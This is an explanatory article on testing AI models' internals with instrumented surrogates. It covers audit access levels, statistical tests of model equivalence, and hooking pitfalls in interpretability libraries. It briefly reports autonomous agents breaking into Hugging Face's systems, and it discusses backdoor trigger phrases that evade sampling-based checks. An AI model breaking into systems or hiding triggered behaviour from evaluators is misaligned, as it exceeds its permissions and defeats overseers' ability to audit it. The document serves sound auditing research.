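# Testing an AI model's internals on an instrumented surrogate instead of the deployed network

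## What an instrumented surrogate is and why tests are run on one

A perturbation test alters something inside an AI model while it is computing and measures how the output changes. The target model is the network researchers want to learn about, in practice one that a company has deployed to its users. Researchers often cannot run the test on the target, or would rather not, so they run it on an instrumented surrogate, a second model that behaves like the target and also exposes the numbers computed between input and output. A result found on the surrogate may not hold for the target, and checking whether it does is harder than it looks.

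### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. It uses weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every user and prompt. A large model has billions of weights. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes from a particular prompt. A forward pass is one run from input tokens to output, and the model makes a new pass for each token of its answer.

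Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers of similar design. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

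Here $h_\ell$ holds one vector per token position, and researchers call these vectors the residual stream. The attention module (Attn) moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own. Each module adds its result to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the vectors for the input tokens plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

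Transformers are convenient to test because each module adds its output to a running sum, so a researcher can alter one module's contribution and let the rest of the pass run as usual.

### Hooks and the four perturbations

A hook is a point in the running code where a researcher can read an activation or overwrite it. Reading the activation shows that some information is present at that point, but not whether the model uses it. The researcher can test that by overwriting the activation.

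Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "The Colosseum stands in the city of". The researcher runs the second prompt, saves the activation of some component, then runs the first prompt with the saved value in place of the component's own. Everything downstream computes from the altered value. Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components $C$ on prompt $x$ as

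$$s_C(x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[C \leftarrow \tilde h_C]})\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\tilde h_C$ is the substituted value, and $M$ is a single number taken from the output. Let $M$ be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If $M$ is 6 in the undisturbed pass and 1 after the patch, the effect is 5, and the component evidently carries much of what separates the two answers.

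Ablation removes a component by setting $\tilde h_C$ in the same formula to zero or to the component's average activation over many prompts. The choice matters because the rest of the network may never receive zero in ordinary use. A component can normally contribute to the output even if ablating it has no effect, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, many behaviours run along several redundant pathways.

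Steering adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream at some layer, so that $h_\ell$ becomes $h_\ell + \alpha v$. To compute $v$, researchers usually take pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour they want and the other its opposite. They record the activations at the last token of each text and average the differences within each pair across all the pairs. The survey gives the example of a medical chatbot that drops sound advice as soon as the patient objects. The operator computes a vector by contrasting examples of keeping to the advice with examples of dropping it, then adds the vector at every step of generation.

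Noise injection adds random numbers to activations. Researchers use it to measure how much disturbance a behaviour withstands, or to remove information that they then restore piece by piece. ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, starts with this second use. The researcher adds enough noise to the input token vectors that the model loses its answer, then restores the clean activation of one MLP at a time during the noisy run. The MLP whose restored activation does most to recover the answer is the one to edit.

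### Why researchers leave the deployed network alone

Software that serves a deployed model commonly groups requests from many users into one pass, so a careless intervention in the model's internals could affect other people's conversations. Few companies would deliberately degrade a paid service for an experiment. Engineers also write serving software for speed, and one standard method is to merge successive operations into a single step on the chip, so hooks can't read the intermediate values. Even a developer's own staff, who have the weights, therefore have good reason to load them into a slower program that exposes these values and experiment there.

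Outside evaluators usually don't have the model's weights in the first place. The common terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind each token. White-box access gives the auditor the weights, activations and gradients (how the output would shift with small changes inside the network), and allows further training of the model. The paper places "de facto white-box" access between grey and white. At this level, the auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. The paper's table of techniques lists studying internal mechanisms and attacking internal activations as possible only from that level up. As of January 2024,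 the publicly known outside audits of leading models had black-box access and some documentation.

Two years later, little had changed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators were still often limited to black-box queries, sometimes with access to the model's written reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received model internals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill that gap. Only the highest gives full access to the internals, and they match it to the code's category of "more innovative" processes, which goes beyond what they consider the state of the art.

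In July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices, and that they could not even query the main model involved. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The first step came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate models for safety risks, and Goodfire, which analyses their internals.

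According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved sets of weights), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. In principle, an assessor needs only a checkpoint to make a hooked copy, provided they may run suitable software on it. Goodfire seems to come closest to having this kind of access. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, reported that Goodfire's researchers will see internal signals from training runs, and that the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It is hard to tell how far this access goes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire is to have, and reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons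 of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it falls well short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic has made a similar commitment, with Accenture's AI business Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the details of what evaluators could access were still being negotiated in October. It also says the companies fear that outsiders will pass proprietary information to rivals. That fear has some basis, since even token probabilities can reveal a network's size and design.

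Access to a model's internals helps some audits more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how many layers of the audited model those networks could read. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, going from no readable hidden layers to one mattered most. These auditors only read activations, whereas a perturbation test also requires the ability to change them.

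*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results come from the system being audited and so reflect how it behaves in practice. An evaluator who tests a surrogate instead loses that guarantee and has to justify applying the results to the deployed system.

### Three kinds of surrogate

How much of that argument is needed depends on what the surrogate is made from.

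A same-weights copy is the target's own weights loaded into software that exposes the internals. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on Llama 70B, whose weights Meta publishes. Anyone with enough hardware can download those weights and patch, ablate or steer the copy without touching the company's service. The copy is still a surrogate because the deployed system runs on different software and often with different settings.

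A replacement model keeps parts of the target model and swaps others for components that are easier for people to read. In Circuit Tracer, a tool described in the survey by Barez and colleagues, cross-layer transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention modules stay. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' output from a small number of active "features", many of which correspond to concepts a person can name. Building a replacement model requires access to the target's internals and a lot of computing. Training the transcoders can take thousands of GPU-hours even for a model of nine billion parameters.

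A trained surrogate is a separate network that has learned to reproduce the target's outputs. The evaluator sends prompts to the target, collects the answers and trains a second network on the pairs, a procedure known as distillation. This requires only an ordinary interface to the target, and Goyal and colleagues note that distillation is one reason companies guard even that level of access. The evaluator owns the second network and can put a hook on every layer.

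Security researchers have long used stand-ins in a related way. In a transfer-based attack, which Casper and colleagues list among the things black-box access allows, the attacker develops a harmful input on a model they control and then tries it on the target. The target's reply shows whether the attack worked. A perturbation to a surrogate's internals can't be checked this way, because the target's interface provides no way to apply it.

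### The inference from surrogate to target

Suppose a researcher ablates a component in layer 20 of a surrogate, and the surrogate starts to comply with requests that it used to refuse. To say anything about the deployed model, the researcher needs four premises:

1. The surrogate and the target give the same outputs in the conditions of use.
2. Their internal parts can be matched, so that "this component in layer 20" picks out something in the target.
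3. Models that match when undisturbed also match when someone perturbs the corresponding parts.
4. The perturbation result bears on the property of interest, here perhaps how easily an attacker could strip out the refusals.

Therefore the target would respond as the surrogate did, and the response is evidence about the property.

Premise 1 is behavioural equivalence, exact or within a stated tolerance. Together with premises 2 and 3, it implies interventional equivalence, meaning that the two models also respond alike to matching perturbations. An evaluator can check premise 1 by comparing outputs, but cannot check premise 3 in a comparable way from outputs alone. A direct check would require perturbing the target, and the evaluator turned to a surrogate because that was impossible or unwise.

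Most of this is close to trivial for a same-weights copy. Layer 20 of the copy has the same weights as layer 20 of the target. If the two programs carry out the same calculation with the same numbers, they will give the same outputs and respond in the same way to the same change. The remaining doubt is whether they do carry out the same calculation, given differences in numerical precision, settings and surrounding software.

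Findings from a replacement model are less certain to hold for the target, because its transcoders only approximate the MLPs. How closely its outputs match the target's has to be measured. The attention modules it retains have exact counterparts in the target, but a transcoder feature corresponds at best to a pattern spread over many neurons, so ablating it may not match any clean operation on the target. Two networks can also produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so a readable proxy may contain features and circuits that the target lacks. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. The proxy may also lack mechanisms that the target has, so researchers who find no mechanism of deception in a replacement model can't conclude that the target has none.

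Training a surrogate aims to make premise 1 true, and the premise is plausible for prompts like those in the training set but increasingly doubtful for prompts less like them. Nothing ensures that the two networks' parts match. The surrogate may have fewer or narrower layers, and even if the designs are identical, neuron 512 in one network need not correspond to neuron 512 in the other. Premise 3 is the most doubtful for a trained surrogate, because training on outputs rewards the right answer however the network arrives at it.

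The fourth premise is unsettled for all three kinds, and would be even if the researcher could perturb the target itself. A surrogate could copy the target's response perfectly and the researcher could still misread what the response means. For example, a single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal. Steering vectors derived from one set of examples also often have weaker effects on related tasks.

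## What it means for two models to behave the same

The first premise requires the surrogate and the target to give the same outputs under the conditions of use. "The same" has several meanings, so an evaluator who reports that a surrogate matches its target may have checked for a much weaker match than the reader assumes.

The serving software picks each token of an answer from the model's probabilities. It divides the logits by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 1, it draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. An evaluator can therefore compare two models' probabilities or only the text they produce.

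### Grades of equivalence

In the strictest sense, two models behave the same if they give identical outputs on every possible input. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many inputs to try. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ different prompts of just ten tokens. The only way to establish it is to reason from how the models are built, for instance by showing that both programs run the same weights through the same arithmetic.

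A weaker standard is that both models give identical next-token probabilities on a test set. An evaluator with access to both models' probabilities can check this, but must compare them at every position of an answer, because models that agree on the first token may differ on later ones. Even two copies of the same network usually fail this standard when run on different hardware, because rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly.

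Evaluators tend to accept two models as behaving the same if their outputs agree within a tolerance on a stated distribution of prompts. For example, they might claim that the two models give the highest probability to the same next token at 99% of positions in last month's customer-service traffic. That result wouldn't show that the models agree on legal questions or requests for malware.

Two models behave the same in the weakest sense when a statistical test can't tell their sampled text apart. Checking this requires only the text, but the result depends on the test and the sample size as well as on the models. A test that can't distinguish two models with 200 answers may do so easily with 20,000.

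### Top-1 agreement and KL divergence

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models give their highest probability to the same token. For $N$ positions, with $p_i$ the target's probabilities at position $i$ and $q_i$ the surrogate's,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_v p_i(v) = \arg\max_v q_i(v)\big\}$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions at one position:

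$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and only three tokens can open the answer:

| First token | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I" | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Both models prefer "Sorry", so top-1 agreement is 100%, and under greedy decoding both always begin with an apology. At temperature 1 the surrogate opens with "Sure" thirty times as often as the target. The KL divergence registers the difference:

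$$0.90 \ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.60} + 0.09 \ln\tfrac{0.09}{0.10} + 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.30} \approx 0.365 - 0.009 - 0.034 \approx 0.321$$

Nearly all of that divergence comes from "Sorry". The "Sure" term has a weight of only 0.01 because the formula weights each token by how often the target produces it. If the evaluator swaps the two models, the divergence is 0.788, with "Sure" contributing 1.02 and the other terms lowering the total. The direction matters for a safety test because the surrogate may have a bad behavior that the target almost never shows.

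KL divergence also determines how quickly we can tell the two models apart from samples. Each token drawn from the target adds 0.321, on average, to the log odds favouring the target over the surrogate, so ten independent draws typically raise the odds by a factor of about 25. At a divergence of 0.001, it takes about 3,200 draws to raise them by the same factor.

Evaluators usually average the divergence over many positions, which can hide a large divergence at the one position that matters. If two models agree at 9,999 positions and differ by 5 nats at one, the mean is 0.0005 nats. Reporting the largest values alongside the mean would show the difference and requires no extra model runs.

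Any score also needs a baseline from copies known to be faithful. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) provides one for open-weight models. Common serving software chooses each token by adding random noise $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to each candidate token's logit $\ell_i$ and taking the token with the highest total, $\ell_i + T g_i$. A verifier who has the weights and the random seed can therefore regenerate the same noise and predict almost every token. Provider and verifier matched on over 98% of tokens when the provider served the model honestly, and often on over 95% when there were minor misconfigurations. A match rate of 96% is therefore lower than honest copies achieve, even though it may sound high.

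Because so many tokens match either way, Karvonen and colleagues score how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's choice and average over many tokens. They report results as AUC, which measures how well a score separates altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score detected 4-bit quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

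The verifier replays the provider's text through the reference copy, so both models predict each token from the same preceding text. Comparing complete answers is a much stricter test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several services under greedy decoding and ran the same models locally, and the outputs never matched exactly. Even if each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, only about 13% of 100-token answers would match completely. After the first mismatch, each model also continues from a different text.

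### Testing a model through its interface

Replay requires the reference weights, which an evaluator who trained a surrogate on a closed model's answers doesn't have. The evaluator may not see probabilities either, and can then compare only the text. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and two others returned none.

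Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a two-sample test, a standard tool for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. They wanted to know whether companies serving Meta's Llama models were really serving the published weights. The procedure works as follows:

1. Fix a set of prompts, a maximum answer length and the sampling settings.
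2. Collect several answers to each prompt from the reference model and from the service.
3. Score the similarity of answers to the same prompt. The preferred score, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.
4. Average the similarity within each model's answers and between the two models' answers, and combine the averages into one statistic.
5. Pool the answers, shuffle them into two random groups and recompute the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. This gives the values to expect if the models were the same. (An evaluator with a cheap reference model can draw both groups from it instead.)
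6. Reject equality if fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one.

The statistic in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With $y, y'$ two answers from the reference, $z, z'$ two from the service and $k$ the similarity score,

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

In the three-token example, two draws from the target match with probability 0.818, two from the surrogate with probability 0.460, and one from each with probability 0.552. The MMD is 0.818 + 0.460 − 2 × 0.552 = 0.174, whereas identical models would give zero.

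In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked five Llama and Mistral models to continue 25 random snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They then altered the models by quantising them or by adding a watermark, a statistical signature in the choice of words. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance of rejecting equality when the models differ. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after 42 optimisation steps, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

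The researchers then tested 31 endpoints that nine providers were running in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is the address at which a company serves a particular model. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, and eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. In the median case, the test missed a real change nearly one time in four. The Hamming kernel compares tokens position by position, so it can also miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model answers "yes always" or "no never" with equal probability, and another answers "yes never" or "no always" with equal probability. Each token is equally common at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero, although the two models never give the same answer. A pass also covers only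 the samples tested, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three "shadow APIs" (services that claim to offer well-known models), warned against treating a pass as certification of faithful serving.

### What counts as the same service

Later work found the test easier to evade than it appeared in 2024. Cai and colleagues studied providers who substitute a cheaper model for a fraction of requests. When an 8-bit quantised version of a large Llama model answered 20% of requests, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when the quantised version answered every request. Text classifiers trained to tell quantised from original models scored around 50%, which is chance. Benchmark scores were no better at telling them apart. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam,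 and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%, while on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher. A provider who recognises audit prompts can also route them to the genuine model.

An honest service can fail a test because its provider adds default instructions, penalises repetition or adjusts the temperature, usually without documenting it. Each of these choices changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore counts a service as honest if any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations could have produced its answers. With thresholds set to tolerate all of these configurations, the MMD test and a rank-based test had zero power to detect 10% substitution in 200 requests.

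The company's method scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, compared with what that model would normally produce. It fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for shifts that affect every answer, then counts the answers that still stand out. When a substitute handled 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. It completely missed one substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. The company adapted the older tests itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

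An audit's result therefore depends on how it defines an honest service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts a rejection as a false positive only when the endpoint serves the claimed model under the reference configuration. A service with different default instructions doesn't meet that definition, but would still count as honest under *API-TAIL*. An evaluator comparing a same-weights copy with a deployed chatbot also has to decide which differences in configuration count. If the perturbation test concerns refusals, a different system prompt may matter more than a slight difference in numerical precision.

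At the other extreme, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that reacts to almost any change. It uses prompts on which two tokens nearly tie as the most likely output. At temperature 0, a small change to a model's weights doesn't affect the output when one token is clearly the most likely, but it can break a tie, so that answers that used to vary become a single token. Finding such prompts requires only sending many random short inputs, three times each, and keeping those that get more than one answer.

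With five such prompts and three samples of each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 on models altered by fine-tuning, pruning or added noise. The next-best text-only test reached 0.61 at the same cost. The method still scored 0.87 on models with a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

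This sensitivity is useful for checking that a service hasn't changed since the evaluator made a copy. It is nearly useless for a trained surrogate, which is a different network and will fail the check immediately. The evaluator already knows the two models differ and needs to know how much they differ and on which prompts.

The deployed model may also change during the comparison. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the identifier OpenAI returned for the backend configuration. They received between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each name, even when the name included a date that supposedly fixes the version. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the identifier covers, so a new identifier doesn't necessarily mean different answers. But a claim that a surrogate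 matches "GPT-4o" is incomplete without the dates of the comparison.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose none of these difficulties arises. The target holds still, the evaluator has defined what counts as a disagreement, and 10,000 prompts drawn independently from real traffic produce no disagreement at all. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ prompts is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

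$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Doctors use the same rule for complications that haven't happened yet. For example, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a 3% risk of it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting it to Hanley and giving it for samples larger than 30.

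For 10,000 clean prompts, the bound is 3 in 10,000. On a service with a million requests a day, that allows up to 300 disagreements a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million clean prompts.

Unlike a passed two-sample test, the bound at least supports a claim about equivalence, namely that the rate of disagreement is below a stated figure at a stated confidence. But it requires the prompts to be drawn independently. Ten thousand prompts made by filling in 100 templates provide much less information than 10,000 independent ones. The bound also applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. If they all came from English customer-service chats, the disagreement rate on Russian chats could still be 100%.

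### A behaviour behind a rare phrase

The hardest case is a behaviour that almost no prompt triggers. For example, a target model might refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a particular five-token phrase, which someone with access to the training data could have planted. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ such phrases, so an evaluator can't try them all.

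If the phrase turns up by accident in one conversation in ten million, a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would need 30 million prompts. Averaged measures also miss it, because even if the two models differ by 10 nats whenever the phrase appears, this adds only one millionth of a nat to the mean KL divergence. The 3/n bound is still correct, since the models do agree on more than 99.97% of ordinary traffic, but it doesn't cover an attacker who knows the phrase and can trigger the behaviour every time.

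A deliberate search for odd prompts is more likely than random sampling to find one where the two models differ, because the evaluator can concentrate on phrases that look suspicious. But if the search finds no difference, the evaluator can't infer a bound like 3/n on how often the models differ, because the prompts don't represent any distribution of use.

The two main kinds of surrogate may differ in whether they contain the mechanism behind a triggered behaviour. If a trigger phrase never occurred in the prompts used to train a surrogate on the target's answers, those answers contain no example of the behaviour, and ablating every component of the surrogate would probably reveal nothing about the trigger. A same-weights copy does contain the mechanism. Both surrogates could agree with the target on all of the same 10,000 prompts, so the reason to prefer the copy comes from how it was built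 rather than from comparing outputs.

Change detection may offer indirect evidence of a hidden trigger. If someone planted the trigger by fine-tuning after the evaluator took a reference sample, the fine-tuning might also have shifted ordinary answers. The results on code fine-tuning and on single training steps make this plausible, although neither paper tested hidden triggers. An alarm would show only that the model had changed. If the trigger was there from the start, the evaluator would have no earlier sample to compare with.

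The argument from construction works only if the evaluator knows that the deployed service runs the same weights as the copy. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, can help by signing a statement of which weights and software produced an answer. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% when such a system served Llama-3 8B to 64 simultaneous requests. Ristea and Mavroudis are less optimistic about cost at commercial scale, because AI services lack the infrastructure to manage the signing keys and the provider has to take part. With a valid signature, the evaluator would know that the copy has the triggered behaviour if the target does, but would still not know the phrase that triggers it.

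## Adding hooks to a copy with the same weights

Loading the target's weights into a second program gives a faithful copy only if that program applies them correctly. A weights file contains named numbers, while the program supplies the order of the steps, the formula for each and the places where a researcher can intervene. Most open models come with code in Hugging Face's Transformers library, written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. Researchers can rewrite that code with hooks built in, wrap it so that hooks attach from outside, or add hooks to the faster software that companies use to serve models.

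### Rewriting the model in research code

TransformerLens is an open-source library for studying the internals of language models. Its older loader, HookedTransformer, is one general transformer that the developers wrote from scratch, with a hook at nearly every step. Loading a model this way involves four steps:

1. Download the weights and settings from Hugging Face.
2. Rename and reshape the weights to fit the library's own code.
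3. Simplify some of the weights algebraically (the default, which the researcher can switch off).
4. Run the library's own forward pass, which calls the researcher's function at each hook.

The main benefit is that hooks have the same names in every supported model. For example, "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" always refers to the residual stream entering the first layer, so an experiment written for GPT-2 needs few changes to run on Llama. There are also hooks inside the attention module, where the original code may have no place to attach one.

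The drawback is that somebody has to reimplement every new architecture, and according to the TransformerLens migration guide, any divergence from Hugging Face's version was a potential bug. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* provides a small example, using a version of GPT-2 that works without its normalisation steps. Each step normally divides a vector by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. TransformerLens overwrote the model's $\epsilon$ with its own, so the loading code has to set it to $10^{12}$ by hand. This makes the divisor about a million for every ordinary input, so the step no longer normalises anything. Without that line, the copy would have normalised activations in a network trained to work without normalisation. The code then runs the same tokens through the copy and the original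 and prints both sets of logits.

Conversion also takes time. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) timed how long four research libraries took to load Llama-3.1 8B on H100 GPUs. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds, and the other three took between 4.5 and 6.0 seconds.

The bigger problem was keeping up with new models. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, which announces a redesign, the maintainer Larson (2026) recalls that the library supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out and that requests for others kept growing. Version 3 still runs the old loader, but Larson expects to remove it in the next major version.

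### What folding does to a perturbation

The algebraic simplification in step 3 consists mainly of folding normalisation weights. It preserves the model's outputs but can change the result of a perturbation test.

GPT-2 uses a normalisation called LayerNorm. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives $\hat x$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale $g$ and adds a learned shift $b$. The next operation multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $c$:

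$$z = W(g \odot \hat x + b) + c = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat x + (Wb + c)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is the matrix with $g$ on its diagonal. The right-hand side is a single matrix and bias applied to $\hat x$, so the library can store $W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ and $c' = Wb + c$, discard $g$ and $b$, and get the same $z$ for every input, apart from rounding. Researchers like this form because $g$ and $W$ always act together, and one matrix is easier to analyse than two.

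But a hook after the normalisation reads $g \odot \hat x + b$ in the raw copy and $\hat x$ in the folded copy. Adding a steering vector $v$ at that hook moves the output by $Wv$ in the raw copy and by $W(g \odot v)$ in the folded one.

In a two-dimensional example with $g = (4, 0.5)$, $W = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, adding $v$ moves the raw copy's output by $1 + 1 = 2$. The folded copy's matrix is $W' = (4, 0.5)$, so the same vector moves its output by $4 + 0.5 = 4.5$. Dividing $v$ by $g$ gives $(0.25, 2)$, which moves the folded copy's output by $4 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, the same as in the raw copy.

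Reducing the steering strength wouldn't fix this in general, because $g$ stretches some directions more than others. Steering with $v = (1, -1)$ changes the folded output by 3.5 but leaves the raw output unchanged. A researcher who tried that vector on the folded copy would report an effect that the deployed network doesn't have.

A vector computed from the folded copy's own activations is already in that copy's units, so the error arises when someone carries a vector from one copy to the other. Other perturbations at the same hook vary in how well they survive:

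| Perturbation | Same effect in both copies? |
|---|---|
| Patching in an activation from another run | Yes, if the saved value comes from the same copy |
| Ablation to the average | Yes, if the average comes from the same copy |
| Ablation to zero | No: the raw copy outputs $c$, the folded copy $c + Wb$ |
| Noise of a fixed size | No: folding in effect multiplies the noise by $g$ |

By default, the library also subtracts the mean from the weights that write into the residual stream, where researchers most often steer. Unlike folding, this changes the stream. LayerNorm removes the mean from whatever it reads, so the model's outputs stay the same, as does the effect of adding a fixed vector to the stream. But the length of the residual vector changes, so a steering strength set as, say, a tenth of that length differs between the two copies. Centring the weights this way is valid only for models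 that use LayerNorm. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so centring their weights would change the function they compute.

The third default concerns attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module. Each head may add a constant, its value bias, to its output. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, the constant comes through unchanged, and the library can move it into the bias of the whole module. Setting that head's output to zero then removes the constant from a raw copy but not from a processed one.

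TransformerLens 3 keeps the raw weights unless the researcher turns on a compatibility mode. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, that mode changes the weights in place, so the researcher must reload the model to get the raw weights back. Reports of perturbation tests should therefore state which form of the weights was used. Published results from the older loader are probably in processed units unless otherwise noted.

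### Wrapping the original implementation

PyTorch builds a model from modules, such as an attention block or an MLP, and lets anyone register a hook, a function that runs just before or after a module and can replace its input or output. A wrapper makes hooks easier to use. The original code still does all the arithmetic, so the researcher doesn't have to trust a second implementation.

NNsight, the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, works as follows:

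1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that refers to the model's internal values, although the model hasn't run yet.
2. NNsight records the operations as an "intervention graph", which lists the values to read, the calculations to do on them and the places to write the results.
3. The graph must contain no loops, because an edit can't depend on a value that the edit itself would change.
4. NNsight runs the model and carries out each recorded operation when the pass reaches it.

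In the paper's example, three lines of code set three neurons to 10 in one MLP of Llama-3.1 8B while the model processes "The truth is the". This changes the model's continuation from "truth" to "lie".

Since the experiment is a graph and not a running program, the researcher can send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded and runs such graphs for many users. The largest model is Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF splits across several GPUs. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, sending the job to NDIF was faster than running it locally when the model had at least about 3 billion parameters.

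Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think a company could offer the same service for a closed model without revealing its weights. This would give evaluators the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues described, allowing them to run perturbation tests on the company's own copy. Anthropic has long had a similar internal system, Garçon, which lets its staff add hooks to large models on a remote cluster. But Garçon runs whatever code the researcher writes, which makes it unsafe for several users to share one model.

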